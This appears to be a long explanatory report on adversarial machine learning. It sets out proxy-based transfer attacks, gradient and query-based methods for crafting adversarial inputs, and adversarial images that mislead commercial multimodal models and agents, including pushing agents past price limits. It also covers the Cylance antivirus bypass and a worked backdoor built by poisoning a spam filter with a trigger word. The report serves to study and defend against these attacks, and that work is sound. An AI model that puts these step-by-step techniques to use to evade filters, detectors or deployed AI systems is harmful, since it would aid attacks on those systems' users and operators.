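The toy model with 10,000 pixel weights shows why a crude proxy can be enough. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can move the sum that decides the model's answer by 1 while changing each pixel by only 0.01. Suppose the attacker's proxy has the right sign for just 6,000 of the weights. The 6,000 correct changes move the sum by 0.6 in the desired direction and the 4,000 wrong ones move it back by 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. That is a fifth of what full knowledge would give, but random changes of the same size would typically move the sum by only about 0.01, in either direction. With the same proxy, the attacker can move the sum by the full 1 by changing each pixel by 0.05 instead of 0.01.

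Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general version of this calculation. Let ε be the largest permitted change to the input, ∇ℓ the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and α the angle between that gradient and the proxy's. For small changes, the extra loss that a transferred attack causes is approximately

Δℓ ≈ ε · cos α · ‖∇ℓ‖

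With white-box access, the two gradients are the same and cos α is 1. If they are at right angles, cos α is 0 and the attack does nothing. The 6,000 correct signs in the toy model give a cosine of 0.2. The last term, the length of the target's gradient, doesn't depend on the proxy, so some targets are easier to attack than others whichever proxy the attacker uses.

Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and Android malware. For the digits, they trained targets and proxies on separate sets of 5,900 images and sent no queries to the targets. Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients had more similar adversarial examples, and attacks transferred better between them. Cutting the proxy's training data to a fifth made little difference for the simpler proxies. In practice, an attacker can't measure the alignment without the target's gradients, but can choose a type of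 proxy that tends to align well.

Demontis and colleagues found that, on average, simpler models made better proxies for evasion. Here "simpler" means the same type of model with stronger regularization, a training penalty that keeps the learned function smooth. A complex model's loss has many small bumps, and an attacker climbing its gradient may stop on one that the target doesn't share. A smooth proxy has fewer bumps, although attacks computed on it need larger changes to the input. For poisoning attacks, the best proxy usually has about the same complexity as the target.

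The formula describes only small steps, and some defences make a model's gradients tiny around its training examples without making the model much harder to fool a little further away. Papernot and colleagues tested one of these, defensive distillation, on a digit classifier. Attacks that used the classifier's own gradients failed, but attacks from an undefended proxy succeeded, so the proxy was more useful than white-box access for that attack method.

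Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples, was a better defence. When Papernot and colleagues trained a target on examples with changes of 0.15, adversarial examples made on a proxy with changes of 0.3 still succeeded 38.54% of the time. When they trained the target on changes of 0.3, the rate fell to 1.31%, although the proxy misclassified 93.55% of the same examples. Increasing the attack's changes to 0.4 raised the rate to 10.30%, so the protection covered roughly the size of change the defender had prepared for.

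### Shared features

Aligned gradients predict transfer, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that separately trained models have them because they learn the same patterns from similar data. Some of these patterns, called non-robust features, predict the right label well but are so faint that a small change to the image can reverse them. A person doesn't notice them, but training rewards a model for using anything that predicts the label.

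Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category, and relabelled it to match. A cat picture altered so that the model classified it as a dog still looked like a cat, but was now labelled "dog". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary ones. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The slight alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps identify real dogs.

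In a stricter version, the researchers replaced each category's label with that of one fixed other category. The visible content then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new model still got 43.7% right.

To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard network, to make the altered pictures and trained five other architectures on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the pictures. Five architectures is a small sample, and the researchers accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who deliberately made adversarial examples that don't transfer and found that a model couldn't learn to classify from them. This fits the theory, but it also shows that some weaknesses are specific to one model.

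*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) revises this account by arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, alterations that resemble real parts of an object should transfer better, and the paper uses this idea to make targeted attacks that transfer well. Later attacks on commercial models rely on a similar idea.

### Targeted attacks and groups of proxies

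An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted one has to produce a particular answer. Targeted attacks transfer much less easily, because the attacker has to use the proxy to find a change that leads to one particular answer, not just away from the correct one. In the MetaMind experiment, the attacker could cause errors but had little control over which ones. As the changes grew, the model read most digits as 4s or 8s. Targeted attacks also take more computation. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses 10 rounds of optimization by default for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

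*MissClick* (2026) measured how often attacks transfer between UGround and OS-Atlas, two models that take a screenshot as input and return the coordinates where an AI agent should click. Untargeted attacks transferred in 14% to 55% of cases, depending on the method and direction, but attacks aimed at a chosen spot transferred in only 2% to 9%. Both kinds transferred better from UGround to OS-Atlas than in reverse. Gradient alignment alone can't explain this difference, because the angle between two gradients is the same in either direction. OS-Atlas may be more sensitive to changes in its input.

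Attackers can improve their chances by using several proxies at once, called an ensemble. They look for a change that works on all of them, which filters out changes that exploit a quirk of only one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of images that make AI agents bypass price limits, tested this against OpenAI's GPT-4o. Attacks computed on a single open model succeeded about 13% of the time with one model and 16% with another. Using both models raised the rate to 41%, but adding a third raised it only to 43%, and a fourth to 45%. The paper presents these as rounded, descriptive figures, so the jump from one proxy to two is more trustworthy than the small gains after it.

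A larger ensemble helps less if its members are all alike. Most of the open models in that study use image encoders related to CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. In a preliminary test, the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder and between 39% and 52% of the time on three other encoders. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that match pictures with captions. One attack computed on a version of CLIP succeeded 81% to 84% of the time on the model it transferred to best, and 52% to 62% of the time on the others.

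### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

Most recent experiments attack multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text. The attacker chooses a source picture, such as a panda, and a target picture, such as a dog. With public encoders as the proxy, the attacker alters the panda picture slightly until its embedding is close to the dog's, then asks a commercial model to describe the result. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models described an altered panda as a dog. The researchers sent such pictures through the models' ordinary browser interfaces, so an attacker with a good proxy needs no more access than an ordinary user.

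Early attacks of this kind often failed on commercial models, and one succeeded only 22% of the time on Google's Bard. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined such failures and found that the alterations were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained little recognizable detail. The commercial models often described the altered pictures with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract".

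The researchers' own method, M-Attack, takes a random crop of the picture at each step and matches that crop to the target picture, which builds recognizable details into small areas. They used three versions of CLIP as proxies and sent no queries to the commercial models while crafting the pictures. M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Of the ways they compared to match the pictures, matching whole pictures brought the embeddings closest together on the proxies but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. An attack that works almost perfectly on the proxy can therefore work poorly on the target, because some of what it exploits is specific to the proxy. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the poor transfer of earlier attacks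 to matching only the embeddings of whole pictures.

Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks built on proxies. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that M-Attack's gradients changed almost completely from one crop to the next, even when the crops overlapped heavily. The second version of the attack averages the gradients of several crops at each step, which keeps what the crops have in common, and uses a more varied set of proxies.

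| Target | M-Attack | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% |

The original attack did worse on the two GPT-6 models than on GPT-4o, so OpenAI's newer models may be harder to fool this way. But it succeeded 85% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is just as recent, so being new doesn't by itself protect a model.

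All these percentages depend on what counts as success. Researchers score how closely the model's description of the altered picture matches the content of the target picture, from 0 to 1, and choose a threshold. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* sets the threshold at 0.3 in one of its tests, low enough that a loosely related description could pass.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) applies stricter thresholds to six commercial models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. At a threshold of 0.8, M-Attack succeeded between 2.1% and 22.4% of the time, while the paper's own attack, which uses five public proxies, succeeded between 17.7% and 54.3% of the time. At 0.9, M-Attack's best result was 6.4%. Attackers can therefore often push a commercial model toward the content they want, but they have much less control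 over its exact words. That may be enough to get a banned picture past a filter, but not to make a model state a particular false number.

Some of these studies also use small test pictures, and few of them. Li and colleagues used 100 pictures of 224 × 224 pixels for their main tests and 1,000 pictures for a comparison with other methods. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of pictures throughout and tests them on 15 models, again with three versions of CLIP as proxies. Because so many studies rely on CLIP, their results are weaker evidence of how well attacks made with other proxies would transfer.

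Physical attacks remain much harder. The stickers that almost always failed on commercial cars were also made using public proxies, but they had to work through a camera, whereas the multimodal studies send the altered file directly to the model.

MITRE rates the use of a pre-trained proxy as Feasible, meaning it has worked only in research, and rates the other two sources of a proxy as Demonstrated. The lower rating looks out of date, because Li, Zhao and their colleagues used unmodified public encoders to fool commercial models.

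### How well the stages fit

Proxy attacks are easier to describe in stages than most attacks on models. The attacker gathers material, trains a proxy, crafts an adversarial example, verifies it and uses it. Each step produces something the next one needs, such as a labelled dataset, a model file or an altered picture, and the attacker can store it for months. Different people can also do different steps. Li and colleagues published their code on GitHub and their finished adversarial pictures on Hugging Face, so someone with no knowledge of gradients could download a picture and start at the last step. ATLAS has a technique for each part of this sequence, so an analyst can record it easily.

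AI Model Access comes long before AI Attack Staging in the matrix, but an attacker who has a pre-trained proxy, or who trains one on gathered data as Demontis and colleagues did, can finish staging before sending the target a single query. Access then begins when the attacker delivers the finished input, so a defender watching the model's interface will see no signs of preparation.

Replication begins with access, then alternates between the two tactics. In the algorithm of Papernot and colleagues, the attacker queries the real model to label a batch of inputs, which is Model Access, then trains the proxy on them, which is Attack Staging, and uses the proxy to choose the next queries. A case study could list six rounds as a dozen alternating steps or as a single entry for each tactic. The shorter version is easier to read, but it hides that the queries and the training depend on each other.

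An attacker who loses access partway through replication keeps the proxy built so far, whereas an intruder whose delivery fails in the kill chain has nothing running on the victim's machine. If Amazon had cut the researchers off after 800 of their 6,400 queries, adversarial examples crafted on their logistic proxy would still have fooled Amazon's model 96.19% of the time, compared with 96.43% at the end. At Google, the same cut-off would have reduced the neural proxy's success rate from 97.17% to 84.50%. To stop the attack, the defender would have had to notice it within the first few hundred queries, and attackers can make that harder by dividing the queries among several accounts.

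## How are adversarial inputs made and tested before use?

An attacker who has a proxy, a copy of the target or only a query interface still has to find an input that fools the model. ATLAS calls this technique Craft Adversarial Data and lists five ways to do it. White-box optimization uses the target's gradients, black-box optimization uses its answers to queries, and black-box transfer uses the gradients of a proxy. In manual modification, the attacker changes the input based on their own idea of what the model responds to. Inserting a backdoor trigger works only if someone has already poisoned the model.

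### Maximizing the loss

The attacker starts with a picture x that the model correctly labels y, and looks for a change δ that raises the model's loss as far as possible within a size limit:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ_i is the change to one colour value in the picture, and ε is the most that any value may change. This limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person shouldn't notice the changes. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer minimizes the loss for that answer instead.

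Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem approximately by treating the model as linear near x. Let g be the gradient ∂L/∂x. For small changes,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term contains only one δ_i, so the attacker can maximize the terms separately. Where g_i is positive, the best choice is the largest allowed increase, +ε. Where g_i is negative, it is −ε. The altered picture is therefore

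x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient computation.

Take a linear model whose input is a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 inputs. Suppose its weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and the attacker shifts every value by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then moves by

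150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is a log-odds, as in logistic regression, a shift of 5.9 can turn 95% confidence in one answer into 95% confidence in the other. On a greyscale 28 × 28 image, which has 784 inputs, the same weights and step would move the score by only 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues write the shift as ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each input stays the same size.

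Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to read handwritten digits. With ε at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the network misread 89.4% of the one-step adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training such a network on randomly altered digits left the error rate between 86% and 91%, while training on one-step adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

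The linear approximation is more useful for creating attacks than for explaining why they exist. Many networks are made up of linear pieces joined at angles, and the approximation assumes that the altered picture stays on the same piece as the original. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the altered picture usually ends up on a different piece, and that the network bends more along the attack's direction than along a random one.

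An attacker can allow for the bends by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, although the attack climbs the loss:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(g_t))

The step size is α, g_t is the gradient at the current picture, and Π returns any value that has gone past its limit to that limit. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, can change by at most 8, and moves by 2 at each step. If the gradient keeps pointing towards a brighter value, the colour value reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the gradient changes sign, the value comes back down.

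Undefended models have almost no resistance to this attack. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), 20 steps were enough to fool Inception v3, a common image classifier, on 99.9% of the test photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 levels.

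### How well current models resist

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues asked whether a better search would do much more damage than projected gradient descent. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The runs produced many different altered pictures, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, so a model that withstood projected gradient descent should also withstand other attacks of this kind.

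They therefore put the attack inside the training. The developer looks for parameters θ that minimize the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In each round of training, the developer runs the attack on the training pictures, then adjusts the model's parameters using the altered versions. The resulting model for CIFAR-10 classified 46% of the test pictures correctly under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

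The best published result is now much higher. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right and 75.28% under attack, with a limit of 8/255. The averages are lower:

| Pictures and limit | Models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost compared with ordinary training |
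|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same architecture or, for about half the models, a related architecture, because Bunzel found no exact match. All the ImageNet matches are exact. The loss of accuracy helps explain why a company might choose not to train this way. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, almost 13 times the best ordinary model's 0.5%.

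*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested more ImageNet classifiers from the same leaderboard on 1,000 pictures. Eleven of them were 38.8% to 53.6% accurate under AutoAttack. All eleven were 2.3 to 6 percentage points more accurate against 100 steps of projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues' conjecture was therefore roughly right, but a developer who tests only with their attack will overestimate a model's robustness.

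A figure of 75% is also less protection than it may seem. AutoAttack can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it gets right when they are unaltered. An attacker with five unrelated pictures of this kind would have about a two-in-three chance that at least one works. The figure holds only for changes within the limit, which an attacker who doesn't mind a visible change can ignore.

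### Searching with scores

Estimating a gradient from an API's scores by changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for the photograph in the linear example, and an attack needs many estimates. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the values at once with random noise. They made n noise patterns u₁ to uₙ, added each to the picture at a small strength σ, subtracted it as well, and compared the two scores P for the answer they wanted:

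g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] · u_i

A pattern counts positively in the sum if adding it gives a higher score than subtracting it, and negatively if adding it gives a lower one. An estimate with 50 patterns takes 100 queries. The estimate is rough, but like the gradient of a crude proxy, it only needs to point in a useful direction overall. The attacker then uses it in projected gradient descent.

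When the API returns only the top answer and its score, the answer the attacker wants doesn't appear at first. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with a picture that already gets that answer. To make a picture of a dog pass as a cat, for example, they would start with a picture of a cat and gradually blend in the dog, adjusting the picture so that "cat" remained the top answer. When the API returned no scores at all, they added random noise to the picture many times and used how often the API still returned the wanted label as a score. Each score took many queries to estimate.

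Their results can be set beside the white-box result on Inception v3, because both experiments used that classifier and a limit of 0.05:

| What the attacker gets back | Goal | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | Any wrong answer | 20 gradient steps | 99.9% |
| All scores | A chosen answer | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| The top answer and its score | A chosen answer | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
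| The top answer only | A chosen answer | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |

The white-box attack had an easier goal, so the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. But the attacks in the three black-box rows had the same goal, and hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. At $2.40 per thousand queries, a price the commercial service Clarifai charged at the time, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all scores and about $6,500 with labels alone. Ilyas and colleagues also produced a targeted adversarial example for Google's Cloud Vision API, which returned scores for no more than ten labels per picture.

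An attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, used random search:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each changing the colours by +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a square at random and change the colours inside it by +ε or −ε.
3. Query the model. If the correct answer's lead over the runner-up has shrunk, keep the square. Otherwise, undo it.
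4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares, and stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

The standard schedule allows 10,000 queries per picture. In attacks on ImageNet classifiers where any wrong answer counted as success, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier method of its kind. It works well partly because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to stripes and squares.

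Square Attack sometimes did better than white-box attacks because it uses random search instead of gradients, so defences that only make gradients useless don't affect it. MITRE describes white-box examples as the most effective against a target, which is usually right. But an attacker with full access can run either kind of attack on their own copy of the model, and following the gradient isn't always the better choice.

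### Searching with labels only

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that an attacker who sees only labels has to search close to the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels, because the label changes only there. Boundary Attack, an early method from 2018, starts with a picture that the model already misclassifies and moves it in small random steps toward the original, correctly classified picture, while keeping it misclassified.

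*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) replaced much of this wandering with a more deliberate search. To fool a model about a picture of a dog, the attacker first mixes in random noise until the label changes, then repeats a cycle:

1. Blend the noisy picture with the original and use repeated halving to find the point where the label flips.
2. From that point, try small random changes and record which side of the boundary each lands on. Their average shows roughly which way leads deeper into the wrong label.
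3. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if the label flips back to "dog", and return to step 1.

Each cycle tends to bring the picture closer to the original. After some number of queries, the attacker has a picture that fools the model but still differs from the original. The table gives that difference as the largest change to any colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, for the median of 100 ImageNet pictures.

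| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong answer | 67 | 60 | 8 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, any wrong answer | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, a chosen answer | 84 | 56 | 23 |

Most people can't see a change of 2 levels, but a change of 84 is obvious. After 10,000 to 15,000 queries, the untargeted version of *HopSkipJumpAttack* needed changes about as small as those of a white-box attack, although the white-box attack had the harder task of producing a chosen answer. The targeted version of HopSkipJumpAttack still needed larger changes than the white-box attack after 25,000 queries.

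*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) targets budgets of fewer than 100 queries. Most label-only attacks still find a point on the boundary and then refine it, and the paper argues that their starting directions are often too poor to fix within 100 queries. It proposes using prior knowledge of where models are weak to choose the starting direction. Such a small budget is a research goal and not yet typical, but label-only attacks already need far fewer queries than the 2.7 million of 2018.

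### Changing a file by hand

Some attackers change inputs by hand instead of optimizing them, which MITRE calls manual modification. They guess which parts of the input matter to the model, change those parts and see what happens. A well-documented example is an attack on CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product whose neural network scores each program file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most benign). *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, got around it.

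Cylance's product could log its scores in detail. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. The researchers then found the encrypted model among the product's files and wrote a small program that loaded it with Cylance's code. Their program gave the same file −0.852764, which matches the logged score on a scale of −1 to 1. They could then score any file without running the rest of the product.

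Next, they studied how the software computed the score. It turned each file into 7,000 numerical features, then reduced these to one score through three matrix multiplications. Many features depended on which strings (runs of text) the file contained. An attacker can easily add strings to the end of a program without affecting how it runs. However, the model contained only hashes of the strings it looked for, and a hash doesn't directly reveal the original string.

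The researchers found a list of exceptions that Cylance had apparently added to correct mistakes on particular families of programs. One entry had the name of an online game, which Skylight Cyber later identified as *Rocket League*. From this, the researchers guessed that the model might also have learned to favour the game's strings. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings and appended them to Mimikatz, whose score rose to 999. By keeping only the strings whose hashes were in the model, they cut the addition to 60 KB.

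According to Skylight Cyber, the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.54% of another 384 malicious files. The researchers got the higher scores in the larger test by adding the strings several times. Vice reported a rate of about 84% in *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), perhaps for adding them once. CERT Coordination Center reported in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that the rate in Cylance's internal tests was 50%, and judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

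BlackBerry Cylance (2019) disputed that the bypass was universal, saying that it got past one of its product's anti-malware components "in certain circumstances". The company announced that it had added checks against tampering to the software that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. "Universal" was too strong for a method that failed on more than a tenth of the larger sample. But the company understated the problem, since its own tests had found that half the attempts worked, and Skylight Cyber had run altered malware on machines protected by the full product without anything blocking it.

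Customers' machines began receiving a patch automatically on 21 July 2019, three days after the disclosure. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it couldn't check the business edition. CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers enough room to evade detection. Adi Ashkenazy, one of the researchers, told Vice that the bias toward games was there because Cylance had been raising false alarms on them. Removing the bias without bringing back the false alarms would be difficult.

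AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the bypass as an ATLAS case study. It is a good example of manual modification because the researchers changed the files by hand, but they had the complete model on their own machine, which is as much access as any white-box attacker has. They could not change every input slightly, because a program has to keep working after the change. The size limit ε would have mattered little, since no person was going to look at the file and notice the extra text.

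MITRE rates manual modification as Realized and the other four ways of crafting adversarial data as Demonstrated. Skylight Cyber's work was research, so the Realized rating presumably rests on other cases.

### The trial run

In the technique MITRE calls Verify Attack, an attacker tests a finished attack before using it, either through an inference API or on an offline copy of the model. An attacker who has optimized a picture on an exact copy already knows that it fools the model, but a separate test is useful when something else could still go wrong.

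Skylight Cyber tested its altered files in two ways. The files got a good score in the offline program, but the product might have had other ways of catching them, such as watching what a program does when it runs. So the researchers also ran the files on virtual machines with the full product installed. An attacker who had tested only the score might not have discovered such a defence until the attack.

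A trial also lets the attacker confirm the attack today and use it later, perhaps when one failure would alert the victim. If many devices run identical copies of a model, one trial can cover all of them. For example, someone who buys one antivirus licence can test a file against the same model that protects thousands of other customers. The result holds only until the model changes, so an attacker would have had to test again after Cylance's patch.

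One query can be enough to check a finished file, because the same model normally gives the same answer to the same file. MITRE cites this and the use of offline copies of the model as reasons verification is hard to detect. MITRE D3FEND's *Verify Attack* entry repeats the definition and doesn't yet link the technique to anything a defender could monitor.

A physical attack needs more trials because its result can vary from one attempt to the next. MITRE suggests that an attacker may verify the attack digitally before carrying it out in the physical world, but a digital test can't show that the printed version will work. A sticker that fools a car on 40% of drives would still succeed on three drives out of three about 6% of the time, and the attacker might wrongly conclude that it was reliable. To be 95% confident that a sticker works at least 90% of the time, the attacker would need 29 successes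 in a row. Wang and colleagues tested each road-sign pattern on three drives, which is enough to find a promising sticker but not to show that it rarely fails.

### When one query does everything

The attack on Cylance fits the idea of stages well. The researchers obtained the model, studied it, altered a file and tested it. After they published the strings in September, anyone could add them to a malicious file without repeating the research. An attacker with white-box access can likewise craft a picture and store it for later use.

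In black-box optimization, a single query can fit three ATLAS labels. Each query in Square Attack sends a candidate image to the target, which is AI Model Access. The attack uses the answer to decide whether to keep the latest square, which is Craft Adversarial Data, and to check whether the candidate already fools the model, which is Verify Attack. An analyst could likewise give all three labels to each of the 11,550 queries in a typical attack by Ilyas and colleagues. A case study that listed access, crafting and verification as successive steps would wrongly suggest that each ended before the next began.

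A single query can complete the staging, evade the filter and cause the harm, depending on what the system does with an input it accepts. Suppose a website automatically publishes any picture that its filter accepts, and an attacker keeps altering a banned picture and uploading it until the filter makes a mistake. The last upload completes the crafting, confirms that the picture works and puts it online. Staging and evasion are separate if the attacker instead sends emails to their own mailbox until one gets past the spam filter, and then sends that email to a victim. The algorithm can be identical in both cases.

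MITRE's descriptions allow for this overlap. According to its entry for black-box transfer, attackers may use the results of Verify Attack to improve their training, in which case verification becomes part of crafting.

Label-only attacks begin with an input that the model already misclassifies. HopSkipJumpAttack starts with a picture full of noise that gets a wrong label, then uses its remaining queries to make the picture look like the original. The attacker decides when it looks good enough, so there is no single query at which crafting succeeds. If the victim cuts off access halfway, a score-based search may leave the attacker with only a picture that the model still classifies correctly, while a label-only search leaves one that the model misclassifies but that a person might notice has been altered.

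## Where does poisoning of training data fall in the sequence?

An adversarial example fools a trained model. An attacker can also interfere earlier by changing the data the model will learn from, which MITRE calls Training Data Poisoning. MITRE's entry covers adding, removing or changing records, altering their labels, and manipulating the feedback a system learns from.

Availability poisoning makes a model perform worse overall. Targeted poisoning makes it wrong about particular inputs, such as photographs of one person, without changing the rest of its behaviour. A backdoor has no visible effect until an input contains the trigger, which the attacker can add to almost any input.

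### A backdoor in a spam filter

Suppose an email provider trains its spam filter on messages that customers have marked as spam or not spam. The filter gives every word a weight and classifies a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. An attacker opens some accounts, sends them scam emails containing the made-up word "zorvane", and marks each one as not spam.

Before the next training run, a typical scam has a total of 6, which in logistic regression means a 99.8% probability of spam. The attacker has labeled such emails legitimate, so training lowers the weights of the words in them. Thousands of honest reports soon raise the weights of ordinary scam words again, but "zorvane" appears only in the attacker's emails, so its weight stays low. If each email lowers that weight by 0.1 at first, and by less as the error shrinks, about 70 emails bring it to −6, which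 cancels a typical scam's total. After 100 emails, the filter gives a scam containing the word a 74% probability of being legitimate.

The provider tests the new filter on ordinary mail. None of the test messages contains "zorvane", so the accuracy looks normal and the provider deploys the filter. Weeks later, the attacker adds the word to a scam and sends it to the provider's customers, and the filter lets it through.

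The amount of legitimate mail hardly matters. If the provider trains on each message once, the attacker's 100 emails push the weight of "zorvane" down 100 times, whether there are ten thousand messages in total or ten million. In a neural network, clean data can interfere more with the attacker's changes because the same parameters handle many different inputs.

### The attacker's objective

When an attacker crafts an adversarial example, the parameters θ are fixed. When an attacker poisons data, θ depends on training that the victim has yet to do. Let P be the poisoned data and ε their share of the training set. The developer's training finds

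θ*(P) = the θ that minimizes (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_P(θ)

where L_clean and L_P are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned data. The attacker's problem contains the developer's:

maximize over P: S(θ*(P)), while accuracy on clean inputs stays above a chosen level

For a backdoor, S is the share of triggered inputs that get the output the attacker wants. The accuracy condition keeps the developer from noticing the poisoning. In availability poisoning, the attacker drops this condition and maximizes L_clean(θ*(P)) instead.

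To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to work out how each change to P affects the whole training run, usually without knowing the other data or the training settings. In the language-model experiments below, researchers instead wrote many documents containing the association they wanted the model to learn, and relied on ordinary training to teach it.

The inner problem is easier to study alone. For example, a model might have one parameter, which training sets to the average of the data. If the clean data average 0 and every poisoned record is 10, a poisoned share of ε moves the parameter to 10ε. The squared error on clean data then rises by 100ε², so poisoning 1% of the data adds 0.01 and poisoning 2% adds 0.04. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that damage generally grows with the square of ε for small ε, when the losses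 are smooth and the model has a well-defined optimum on clean data.

Language models didn't follow this rule in experiments by Halder and colleagues. When they corrupted part of the training text, performance on clean text worsened roughly as a power of ε, but the power wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest this happens because limiting the influence of rare, extreme examples protects a model from poison but also discards useful information. In a simplified regression model with a moderately heavy tail of extreme examples, this trade-off gives a power of 2/3 or 3/2, depending on how much data there is for each parameter. Cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth if the power is 2, but only to about a twentieth if it is 2/3. They present the link between the regression model and real language models as a hypothesis.

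### Expired domains and timed edits

Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could do it. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, so users have to download the pictures themselves. If a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. People who download the dataset afterwards get the new pictures with the old captions.

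Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and what the available ones cost:

| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
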